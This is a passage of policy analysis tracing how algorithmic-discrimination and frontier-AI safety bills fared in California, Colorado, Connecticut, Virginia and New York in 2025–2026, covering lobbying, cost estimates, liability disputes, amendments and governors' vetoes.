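AB 1018 applied to the state's own software, so the Senate Appropriations Committee asked public bodies what it would cost them. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterwards. The committee thought state agencies together might spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with similar figures for local governments and the courts. The Department of Justice, which would have enforced the law, put its own costs at $2.5 million or less. Nearly all of the projected expense therefore came from government use of automated systems rather than from enforcing the law against companies. A frontier bill doesn't create these compliance costs, because no California agency trains frontier models.

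Some of the estimates look doubtful. The State Water Board warned that the definition of an automated decision system could include Excel workbooks, though the bill's final text excluded spreadsheets by name. The prison system reported that it used no such systems, but listed several risk-scoring tools that might count. According to LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*, the state's technology department had concluded in May 2025 that no state agency used high-risk automated systems. If that was true, the agencies' compliance costs should have been small.

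The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, estimated the cost at up to $300 million a year. It also warned that courts could lose the software they use to assess defendants before trial, because nonprofits and universities developed some of it and had little financial reason to comply with a demanding California law. This warning seems more serious than the Water Board's objection. Bauer-Kahan had set out to regulate such software, not remove it from the courts, though its critics might welcome its loss.

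The fiscal committees in both chambers passed AB 1018 off the suspense file, by 10 votes to 3 in the Assembly and 5 to 2 in the Senate, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*. But the cost estimates gave opponents an official figure in the hundreds of millions of dollars to quote to other senators and the governor.

### One weekend in September 2025

The Assembly had passed AB 1018 by 50 to 16 in June. On 5 September, Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments that excluded certain generative AI systems, added exemptions and shortened how long companies had to keep documents. The amendments did not satisfy the bill's opponents. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told CalMatters that she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill AB 1018 that week than she had ever seen opposing any other AI bill. TechNet ran video advertisements against it.

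On 12 September, Bauer-Kahan announced that she would hold the bill until 2026 to allow "productive conversations with the Governor's office" (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *1018 Legislative Update*, 2025). Gordon thought the bill could have passed but that its backers needed to work with Newsom first. If she was right, the prospect of a veto was enough to stop it.

The legislature gave SB 53 its final approval that same weekend, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), the law lost safety and liability provisions because of lobbying by the technology industry. Losing them made it easier to sign. So did following the report of Newsom's own expert group, while Bauer-Kahan had no comparable report to cite.

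Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley who has audited algorithms for discrimination, was disappointed that AB 1018 "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time". Her complaint resembles the argument that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms, but there is little sign that SB 53 took votes from AB 1018. Wiener, the author of SB 53, voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to FastDemocracy, he also asked to move it to the inactive file, presumably on Bauer-Kahan's behalf, since she had already announced the delay. The distraction argument would be stronger if it were about the governor's attention, which is harder to observe.

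Newsom did receive one bill on automated decisions that autumn. SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to give workers 30 days' notice before starting to use an automated system, and to let workers request, once a year, the data behind a firing or disciplinary decision. To get the bill through the legislature, McNerney removed the right to appeal and a ban on predicting workers' political beliefs or emotional states.

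Newsom vetoed the bill in October. He wrote that the notices would cover even innocuous tools, and that the state should first see how well its new privacy regulations worked. Regulations that had needed no vote in the legislature thus gave him a reason to reject the bill.

### Who supported and opposed the bills

Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 53 and supported AB 1018. It seems to be the only sponsor of a frontier bill that publicly backed a discrimination bill in the same session. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 57 supporters of AB 1018 in September 2025, and the list does not include SB 53's other two sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, or the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. At least one group therefore backed both bills, and the full number is probably higher, because some of the 57 may have endorsed SB 53 without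 sponsoring it.

None of these four catastrophic-risk groups opposed AB 1018 either, and they appear to have stayed out of it. Their support might not have changed much, because the bill already had the backing of unions, civil rights groups, consumer organisations, Common Sense Media and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The same list contains about 85 opponents, a ratio of roughly three to two, which is much better than SB 1047's. But SB 1047 passed both chambers and AB 1018 did not, so who the opponents are matters more than how many there are.

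Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) gives technology companies much of the credit for stopping AB 1018. They certainly tried. Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed both SB 1047 and AB 1018. But about a third of the opponents on the Senate's list came from health care or from banking, credit and payments, and many others had no stake in frontier models:

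| Sector | Opponents of AB 1018 | How the 2025 bill would have affected them |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Kaiser Permanente, Sutter Health, California Hospital Association, California Medical Association | Notices and appeals when software helps decide on care or coverage |
| Banks and lenders | California Bankers Association, California Credit Union League, Mortgage Bankers Association | Appeals against automated credit decisions, on top of federal rules on notices |
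| Insurers | Personal Insurance Federation of California, National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies | Notices and appeals for decisions on cover and price |
| Recruiters and personnel managers | American Staffing Association, Society for Human Resource Management | Notices and appeals for job applicants and workers |
| Public bodies | Judicial Council, Los Angeles County, University of California | The same duties as companies, paid for from public budgets |
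| Education | College Board | Duties when its scores affect admissions or placement |

No landlords' association appears on the list, although tenant screening was one of the uses Bauer-Kahan most wanted to regulate. Landlords may have relied on the chambers of commerce to lobby for them.

Some of these opponents made specific complaints that had little to do with AI companies. The credit unions and their allies argued that federal law already requires lenders to explain a refusal and let the applicant dispute the information behind it. They added that an appeal would require manual underwriting, which mortgage lenders had not regularly used for nearly 30 years. That is a fair point about cost, though a borrower wrongly rejected by software might reply that she needs an appeal because lenders rarely underwrite manually.

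Hospitals and counties are also harder for a legislator to dismiss than a venture capital firm, because most districts have a hospital and a county government, and these employ many of the voters. Frontier bills have rich and vocal opponents, but discrimination bills create work for organisations in every district.

### How AB 1018 shrank and died

AB 1018 was inactive for almost a year. Bauer-Kahan revived it on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session ended, with amendments that removed most of what made it a discrimination bill. More amendments followed a week later.

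| | September 2025 | After 21 August 2026 | After 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' impact assessments | Before release and every year | Removed | Removed |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | Removed | Removed |
| Explanation after a decision | For everyone affected | Only after an adverse outcome, within 30 days | The same, but the person must ask for the details |
| Correction and appeal | For everyone affected | Mostly after an adverse outcome | Only from deployers with more than 25 employees |
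| State agencies | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and other public bodies | Attorney general and other public bodies | Attorney general only, with a limited chance to fix violations first until 2030 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Both rounds also added exemptions, including some for medical devices, health care organisations covered by federal privacy law, and lenders that follow federal credit law. By then the bill no longer covered criminal justice, which should have answered the courts' main complaint.

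The result closely resembles the law Colorado had enacted in May. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), a deployer could give notice before a decision by posting a general one on its website. The rejected warehouse applicant would have received a letter within 30 days describing the decision and the software's part in it. She could then have asked which of her characteristics the software measured, where the data came from and which factors had weighed disproportionately on the outcome. The answer to the last question would have given her more information than she gets under Colorado's 2026 act. But the vendor of the ranking tool would no longer have had to find out whether the tool ranked Black applicants lower.

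The bill now had notices but no assessments, nearly the reverse of what the Chamber of Commerce coalition had offered to accept in April 2025. That offer may have been only a bargaining position. Still, a bill built around private self-assessment would have been closer to what fairness advocates need to detect discrimination, provided officials could see the results.

The cuts won over very few opponents. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the Orange County Business Council called the first round "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed because the bill still created a new compliance and liability framework. Between 22 and 30 August, the California Bankers Association, California Life Sciences and the payments company Fiserv dropped off the Senate's list of opponents, while two counties, an association of private colleges and the state insurance department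 joined it. Counties had good reason to object because the final amendments exempted state agencies but not local ones.

The official analysis of AB 1018 did not keep up with the amendments. The 30 August version still listed UC Health's $42 million cost estimate, which included audits that the bill no longer required. It also quoted supporters who argued that the bill would ensure testing for discriminatory outcomes. A senator who relied on it would have overestimated both the bill's cost and its benefits.

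SEIU California also went from co-sponsor in the 24 August analysis to supporter in the 30 August one, leaving TechEquity Action as the sole sponsor. The reason is unclear, but the union had asked for tests and audits and may not have wanted to sponsor a bill without them.

California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so the amendments of 28 August left only the last day of the session for a vote. The Senate would have had to pass AB 1018 that day, and the Assembly would then have had to approve the changes. CalMatters' record ends on 30 August, when the bill was ready for a vote that apparently never took place. Like AB 412, it would have to start again as a new bill.

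### What Newsom signed in 2026

McNerney had more success with a smaller bill. His SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026", forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they fire or discipline someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other state has such a ban. The Senate gave final approval by 28 votes to 10 on 31 August (California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2026), and Newsom signed the bill on 30 September.

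SB 947 avoids the objection in Newsom's veto of SB 7. SB 7 required notice before an employer started using a tool. SB 947 requires it only after a decision to fire or discipline someone, so an employer that uses software to plan shifts has nothing to disclose. But SB 947 does not cover hiring, so it would not help the warehouse applicant, and it does not require anyone to test for discrimination. The employer also first judges whether it relied "primarily" on the software, the weakness that made New York City's hiring law so easy to avoid.

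Politics had also changed. Union leaders had told Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for his expected presidential campaign, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). He signed seven and vetoed two, which would have protected health care workers. SB 947 had both union pressure behind it and narrower drafting, so it is hard to separate their effects. Bauer-Kahan narrowed AB 1018 much further and still did not get a vote, which suggests that narrowing alone is not enough.

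The other bills Newsom signed that day show how advocates can win part of what they want. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), employers must now disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. Developers of software that supports clinical decisions must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. This requirement resembles the duty of care in Colorado's 2024 act but applies to only one industry. Catastrophic-risk advocates also have reason to welcome a new law that requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check what genetic material they ship.

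Newsom had signed the two audit bills by 15 September, according to Tobey and colleagues. Bauer-Kahan's bill creates a registry of AI auditors, and McNerney's directs a state agency to approve and regulate independent organisations that assess the risks of large AI models. The two lawmakers had partnered in June, according to Webster's *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (2026). Review under the new system is voluntary, according to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), so the system, unlike Illinois's law, does not require any frontier developer to hire an auditor.

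The registry may eventually help fairness advocates more. In 2025, the Chamber of Commerce coalition argued against AB 1018's audits partly because there were few auditors and no standards of care for them. If the registry attracts competent auditors, that objection will be harder to make against the next bill. For now, a company that suspects its hiring software would fail an audit can choose not to have one.

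## Why did Colorado repeal its discrimination law while Connecticut combined the two agendas?

The Colorado law that AB 1018 came to resemble replaced a stricter one. In 2024, two Democratic state senators, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and James Maroney of Connecticut, wrote identical bills on algorithmic discrimination as a model for other states or Congress, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Colorado passed its version that May and replaced it two years later, before it had taken effect. Connecticut never passed Maroney's original bill, but in 2026 it enacted his SB 5, which does less about discrimination and adds a section on frontier models.

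### A reluctant signature

As Rodriguez's SB 24-205 neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced he would veto Maroney's bill. Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, could either kill his own bill or make Colorado the only state with such a law. The administration of Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, wanted a task force instead. Rodriguez went ahead, and the bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7.

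Polis, an internet entrepreneur before he entered politics, signed the bill "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. He warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime" and hoped that it would start a national conversation. A week later, business groups told him in a letter that they shared his concerns and that the "overwhelming majority" of their own remained unaddressed (*SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024, published by AFSA, a lenders' trade association).

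Some people thought the bill was too weak. The attorney general's office testified that it did not contain enough guardrails. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the big criticism when it passed was that it was "an incredibly business-friendly bill". Start-ups and venture capitalists turned against it almost immediately after it passed.

In June 2024, Attorney General Phil Weiser joined Polis and Rodriguez in an open letter promising to revise the law. Their ideas included regulating developers rather than the smaller businesses that use their software, and replacing proactive disclosure with more traditional enforcement, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025). Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, had therefore agreed to reconsider its most demanding disclosures more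 than a year and a half before any company had to make them.

### Developers and deployers fall out

A working group of 26 people, including lobbyists and four lawmakers, spent the rest of 2024 on the problem. Its final report listed more disagreements than agreements. In April 2025 Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, which would have exempted more small businesses, narrowed the right to appeal and removed the duty to report risks of discrimination proactively. He dropped the bill after developers and deployers both said it did not go far enough, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*.

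Stauss told the IAPP that one reason for the failure was a dispute between the two sides over which should be responsible for a model's use. Each side has a reasonable case, since the vendor of a ranking tool doesn't see how an employer uses the rankings, and the employer doesn't know how the vendor built the tool.

Weiser sided with the deployers. In his written testimony, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he suggested that they might only have to disclose that they use AI, while developers other than start-ups did the testing. He also worried that policing so many deployers would be "a massive enforcement challenge for our department". He asked for a year's delay, as did Polis and four other prominent Democrats in a letter quoted in KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025). Representative Brianna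 Titone, who had co-sponsored the 2024 law, blocked the delay with a filibuster, according to Simon's *Colorado’s AI Act*.

Polis put the law on the agenda again that August, in a special session he had called mainly to close a state budget shortfall. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's new bill. The dispute was now about *joint and several liability*, which would let a victim of discrimination recover all her damages from either the developer or the deployer, regardless of which was more at fault.

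Democratic leaders thought they had a deal on the night of Sunday 24 August, but it collapsed the next morning. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labour, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, said only that the deal "fell short", according to the Kiowa County Press. Big technology companies were not the only opponents, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision "harmful", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). Rodriguez had also made the provision harsher during the debate by removing its safe harbours, as Simon recounts, and his offer to withdraw it came too late.

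The legislature settled for moving the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Titone took her name off the bill in protest.

### The governor's working group

In October 2025 Polis appointed a second group, which included no lawmakers or lobbyists. It had 19 voting members by The Gazette's count, and only five had served on the first group. They met in private with a professional facilitator. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025) describes three blocs: developers, the companies and agencies that use AI, and labour and advocacy groups. The format resembled one the Chamber of Commerce had proposed in August.

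The members included Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, and Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist. The advocates included Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative. Hospitals and school districts also had seats. Shortly before its final vote, the group was still arguing about whether to exempt hospitals and insurers.

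On 17 March 2026 Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously on a framework to replace the 2024 law. But Coltrain and Klamann report in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every member had also voted for "targeted revisions", and not necessarily the same ones. Titone told CPR News (2026) that the yes votes came with "many caveats".

The framework resolved the liability dispute by dividing damages according to fault. Suppose a court awards the rejected warehouse applicant $100,000 for discrimination, and finds the employer 70% responsible and the vendor of the ranking tool 30%. Under the August 2025 proposal, she could have collected the full $100,000 from the vendor. Under the framework, the vendor owes her $30,000, and she may never collect the rest if the employer is bankrupt. The vendor owes nothing if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor did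 not intend, advertise or agree to. This protected developers from paying for their customers' mistakes, but also prevented them from shifting all the blame to those customers.

### What the advocates gave up and gained

Rodriguez introduced the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May, less than two weeks before the session ended. Nobody spoke against it at its first hearing, and no group focused on catastrophic risk spoke. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the state teachers' union as supporters, along with the Colorado Technology Association and the hospital association. Consumer Reports, the workers' rights group Towards Justice and a local of the Communications Workers of America asked for amendments.

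The ACLU of Colorado, Towards Justice and Consumer Reports had earlier signed a joint letter with others, according to Public Interest Coalition's slide presentation to legislators, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, which also praised the 2024 law's impact assessments. At the hearing, the ACLU backed a bill without those assessments, while the other two asked for changes. By joining the talks, advocates had won some influence over the text but had also become its defenders. Fox, who had negotiated the framework, warned legislators that changes from outside the group "may disrupt the balance and compromise" (Woodruff, 2026, *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*).

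They had given up the duty of care, the risk assessments and the reports to the attorney general, and the business side had kept out a private right of action. Rodriguez himself described the bill as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". Robert Lindgren of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state labour federation, said workers would have fewer protections, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026).

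Their main gains were in liability and enforcement. The March framework would have given companies 90 days to fix a violation without a penalty, which Rodriguez called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill cut this period to 60 days and set it to end in 2030. The bill also voids contracts that shield a company from liability for its own discrimination. This may also have been a late gain, because the framework left contracts between developers and deployers alone, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Both changes went against business groups, which suggests that the legislature did more than ratify a private deal.

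The Senate passed the bill by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, much wider margins than in 2024. An alliance of labour and consumer groups called it "a good first step". Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted yes but said it did "nowhere near enough", according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Rodriguez said at the signing that "nobody's happy with" the new law "but everyone can live with" it, Klamann reported in *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination*.

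### xAI's suit and the pause in enforcement

On 9 April 2026, between the framework and the bill, xAI sued in federal court to block the 2024 law. xAI argued in its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), that the law forced developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". xAI also objected to an exemption for software that companies use to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which it said wrote discrimination into law.

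The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, in the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent even unintentional disparities. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) accused such laws of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". In its complaint, it argued more carefully that disparities are inevitable, so a company facing liability would adjust its system until they disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) reproduces the passage.

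This argument also matters to fairness advocates outside Colorado. If a hiring tool advances Black applicants at two thirds the rate of white applicants, an employer could add points to Black applicants' scores, which would treat people differently by race. Or it could stop penalising gaps in employment for all applicants. The Justice Department's complaint is stronger against the first response than the second. No court has decided whether the 2024 law pushed companies too far towards the first.

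Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause, partly because the legislature was expected to change the law. A magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. Scace's summary called the order a temporary restraining order, but the docket shows that it was a stay and that the judge did not find the law probably unconstitutional.

The pause also covers the replacement law. xAI can ask for an injunction within 28 days after Attorney General Weiser adopts final rules, and the state cannot investigate or punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides that request. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December 2026, xAI has until 28 January. If the court then decides on 1 April, the state cannot act on violations that occurred before 16 April, even though the new act takes effect on 1 January.

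The parties could still end the case sooner. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the new act omits the diversity exemption. The act also drops the duty that the Justice Department attacked. Klamann wrote that the suit now appeared moot, but it was still open in mid-November.

### Why the 2024 law fell

Money cannot fully explain Colorado's repeal. Rodriguez blamed "massive amounts of money" and told a Senate committee that the sums spent on the issue could have "built us our own ballroom". The lobbying was heavy, but 150 lobbyists won only a five-month delay in August 2025.

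Businesses blamed the cost of complying. Burrows, whose firm works with dozens of companies, said the law placed "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses". Business leaders also pointed to the software company Palantir, which moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026. The move is weak evidence, since the law had not yet taken effect. School districts and hospitals had more convincing complaints. Many would have had to assess software they had bought from someone else, and some feared that appeals would take up most of their staff's time. Like the opponents of AB 1018 in California, they were spread across the state.

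But the burden on deployers does not explain why the 2026 law also stopped requiring developers to describe how they had tested for discrimination. Weiser had suggested moving the testing to developers. The working group, where developers had their own bloc, instead removed the testing requirement for everyone.

Flaws in the law's text were a smaller factor in the repeal. Weiser argued that legislators had moved too quickly and that AI and ordinary software "are not easily distinguished", which made the law's reach hard to predict. Legislators could have fixed this with better definitions. Industry rejected SB 25-318 even though it would have dealt with several specific complaints.

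Rodriguez said that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI", and he presented the new bill as a response to that shift. xAI's lawsuit came too late to shape the bill, which was nearly identical to a framework the working group had published three weeks before xAI sued. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which singled out Colorado, may have had some effect, since the working group was meeting at the time.

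The suit probably made the compromise harder to refuse. Until April, advocates who disliked the framework could hope for deadlock, because without a deal the 2024 law would take effect on 30 June. Coltrain and Klamann describe that law as a "cudgel" to force negotiations. Once the court paused enforcement, deadlock would have left advocates with a stronger law that the state could not enforce.

Governor Polis's doubts about the original law are the most consistent factor in its repeal. He had tried to turn the bill into a task force, signed it reluctantly, put it before a special session and appointed the group that drafted its replacement. He also supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He told the second working group in a letter that "Colorado should not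 go it alone". At the signing he said that replacing the old law would "boost Colorado innovation and entrepreneurship", according to 710 KNUS's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*.

Governor Polis could not repeal the law by himself, and the legislature refused to do so in 2025. Legislators seem to have changed their minds because there was now a text that hospitals, schools, business groups and the ACLU would all accept. Polis created the process that produced it, and deployers' complaints gave legislators a reason to vote for it that had little to do with technology companies.

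### Connecticut's SB 5

Maroney had no law to defend because Lamont's veto threat stopped his bill in 2024. Lamont threatened another veto in 2025, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. The version that passed, SB 5, is titled "An Act Concerning Online Safety". The House approved it 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Lamont signed it on 27 May 2026, according to the law firm Hunton (2026), though Holland & Knight (2026) give 29 May.

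The act has 39 sections, which take effect between October 2026 and January 2028. Its main parts would appeal to different groups:

| Part of SB 5 | What it requires | Who would want it most |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Developers set up an anonymous channel for employees to report risks, and regularly update company leaders on what they are doing about them | Catastrophe-oriented advocates |
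| Employment decisions | Employers disclose the use of automated tools that help decide on hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | Fairness-oriented advocates |
| Layoffs | Employers disclose when job cuts are related to AI | Unions |
| Companion chatbots | Operators detect and respond to talk of self-harm, and disclose that the user is talking to AI | Child-safety groups |
| Synthetic content | Some AI-generated content carries a watermark or a record of its origin | Groups concerned about deepfakes |
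| Regulatory sandbox | The state prepares a programme in which companies can test products under relaxed rules | Industry |

The frontier section has coverage thresholds similar to those in Illinois, according to *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line in Illinois, Connecticut and New York* (Duball and White, 2026). The section protects whistleblowers, as the California model does, but apparently doesn't require developers to publish a safety framework. It is therefore useful mainly to people who work for a developer. An engineer who finds that a model can evade its monitoring is protected if she warns her company's leaders, but the public may learn nothing.

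The employment section combines the tests from Colorado's two laws. It applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor used to make or materially influence" a decision (act quoted in Mondaq, 2026). The rejected warehouse applicant would therefore probably learn that software had ranked her, if her employer deployed the tool on or after 1 October 2027. The section would not apply if a landlord's software rejected her for a flat, though Colorado's 2024 law would have covered that decision.

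SB 5 also makes clear that using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim. This may help a job applicant who already has evidence of bias, but a notice gives her little such evidence. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes SB 5 as a set of requirements for particular high-risk uses rather than a comprehensive system of governance.

Sources differ on two other parts of the act. Duball and White report that it prohibits people under 18 from using AI companions, while Holland & Knight refer to rules for companions "that could be used by minors", which suggests a narrower restriction. Duball and White also report that the state will create the sandbox by January 2028, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes only planning for one.

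Maroney probably combined the two agendas by assembling measures that Lamont would sign, after Lamont's opposition had removed the impact assessments that fairness-oriented groups wanted. There is little sign that the two groups of advocates bargained with each other. Duball and White describe a compromise between Maroney, other lawmakers and Lamont after three years of debate. Maroney, who also wrote the state's privacy law, called the result "a start" and drew attention to its workforce training, which neither group had made a priority. The sections also do not depend on one another, and a whistleblower channel at frontier developers does not compensate fairness-oriented groups for losing the assessments.

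It is less clear how much each group contributed to its own section. Catastrophe-oriented advocates may well have asked for the whistleblower rules, which closely follow California's. They could have done this by using a bill that was already moving, without negotiating with the fairness side. The frontier section was also easy for legislators to add because it imposes no duties on Connecticut's hospitals, schools or small employers.

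### Virginia as a comparison

Virginia's experience helps test the explanations for Colorado's repeal. In 2025 its legislature passed HB 2094, which would have imposed Colorado-style duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, objecting among other things to the burden on start-ups and small firms. The veto came more than a year before the Justice Department went to court against Colorado, so such a bill could fail without a federal lawsuit.

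Polis and Lamont are Democrats, so opposition to these bills was not purely Republican. All three governors resisted a broad discrimination law that their legislatures had passed or were close to passing. Colorado differed because Polis signed the bill and then sought changes.

Virginia replaced the governor who had vetoed HB 2094 with a Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, but that was not enough to bring the bill back. When the legislature returned to AI in 2026, it passed HB 797, which only commissions a study of independent verification, meaning checks of AI systems by outside bodies. The comparison with HB 2094 is imperfect, because by 2026 legislators could see both Colorado's difficulties and Trump's executive order. For now, Virginia's developers and deployers have no new duty under either bill to test for discrimination or to tell people about automated decisions.

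## How did frontier laws pass in New York and Illinois, and what happened to discrimination bills there?

On 12 June 2025 the New York Senate passed both a frontier bill, the RAISE Act, and a discrimination bill, the New York AI Act (S 1169). Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to replace most of its text in the next session. The Assembly did not take up the New York AI Act in 2025, or after the Senate passed it again in June 2026. Illinois has enacted laws on both subjects, but its discrimination law is a short addition to an existing statute and requires no audits or impact assessments.

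### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote RAISE to prevent disasters that kill or injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, championed the bill, and it calls the bill's passage a win for an AI safety movement that had been losing ground.

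The legislature did not send Hochul the bill until 9 December, which left six months for lobbying. The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), says that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. Their main argument was that state laws should be uniform so that companies know what to expect, according to *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (Axios, 2025). In June there was no obvious text for New York to match, but by the end of September lobbyists could cite California's SB 53.

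Hochul opened negotiations with a near copy of SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto RAISE if the sponsors refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an initial stalemate and then a compromise:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Agreed in December 2025 |
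|---|---|---|---|
| How the law selects companies | Cost of computation | Revenue | Revenue |
| Unsafe models | Ban on release | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | Also a belief that a threat is imminent | Only a definite incident | Also a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |

Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". Bores said it proved that California's SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the new law does not go substantively further than California's. The article is closer to the truth about what companies must publish, since both laws require frameworks that cover the same subjects, but it gives too little weight to the new office's power to write rules.

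Losing the cost test probably hurt catastrophe-oriented advocates most. The original bill would have covered well-funded start-ups with little revenue, as well as Chinese developers, which generally earn less than American ones. The ban on releasing unsafe models, like the similar ban in SB 1047, did not become law.

Hochul signed the bill days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. She said it created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. She could therefore defy Trump while giving the industry most of the text it wanted. According to AI Law Wiki, the Senate voted 58 to 1 in January 2026 for the chapter amendment that carried out the deal. The Assembly passed it in March.

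### The campaign against Bores and a second RAISE Act

While the bill awaited Hochul's decision, Bores was running for Congress in New York City. In November 2025 Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, named him as its first target. Legislators in other states who were considering frontier bills would almost certainly have seen that sponsoring one could make them targets too.

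The threat did not stop RAISE or make Bores avoid AI regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that he had made it a major political issue. In June 2026, the Assembly unanimously passed his bill restricting how chatbots interact with children. Hochul, who was campaigning for re-election partly on reining in large technology companies, signed it on 28 October, six days before the election.

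Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright have since introduced a RAISE Act 2.0, which would do much more than require disclosure. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* lists quarterly reports on automated AI research and computing resources, risk assessments every 90 days, and independent safety examiners licensed by the state. Regulators could restrict some computing when they found serious risks, and initial penalties could reach $1 million a day. In early November 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee.

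New York also plans to have its research centre test AI models instead of taking companies' word for their safety, according to Shanklin (2026), *New York will independently test AI models*.

### What the New York AI Act would require

Senator Kristen Gonzalez's S 1169 would regulate automated decisions much as Colorado's 2024 law was meant to, and would also require outside audits. The June 2026 version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), would require developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, which include any system that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

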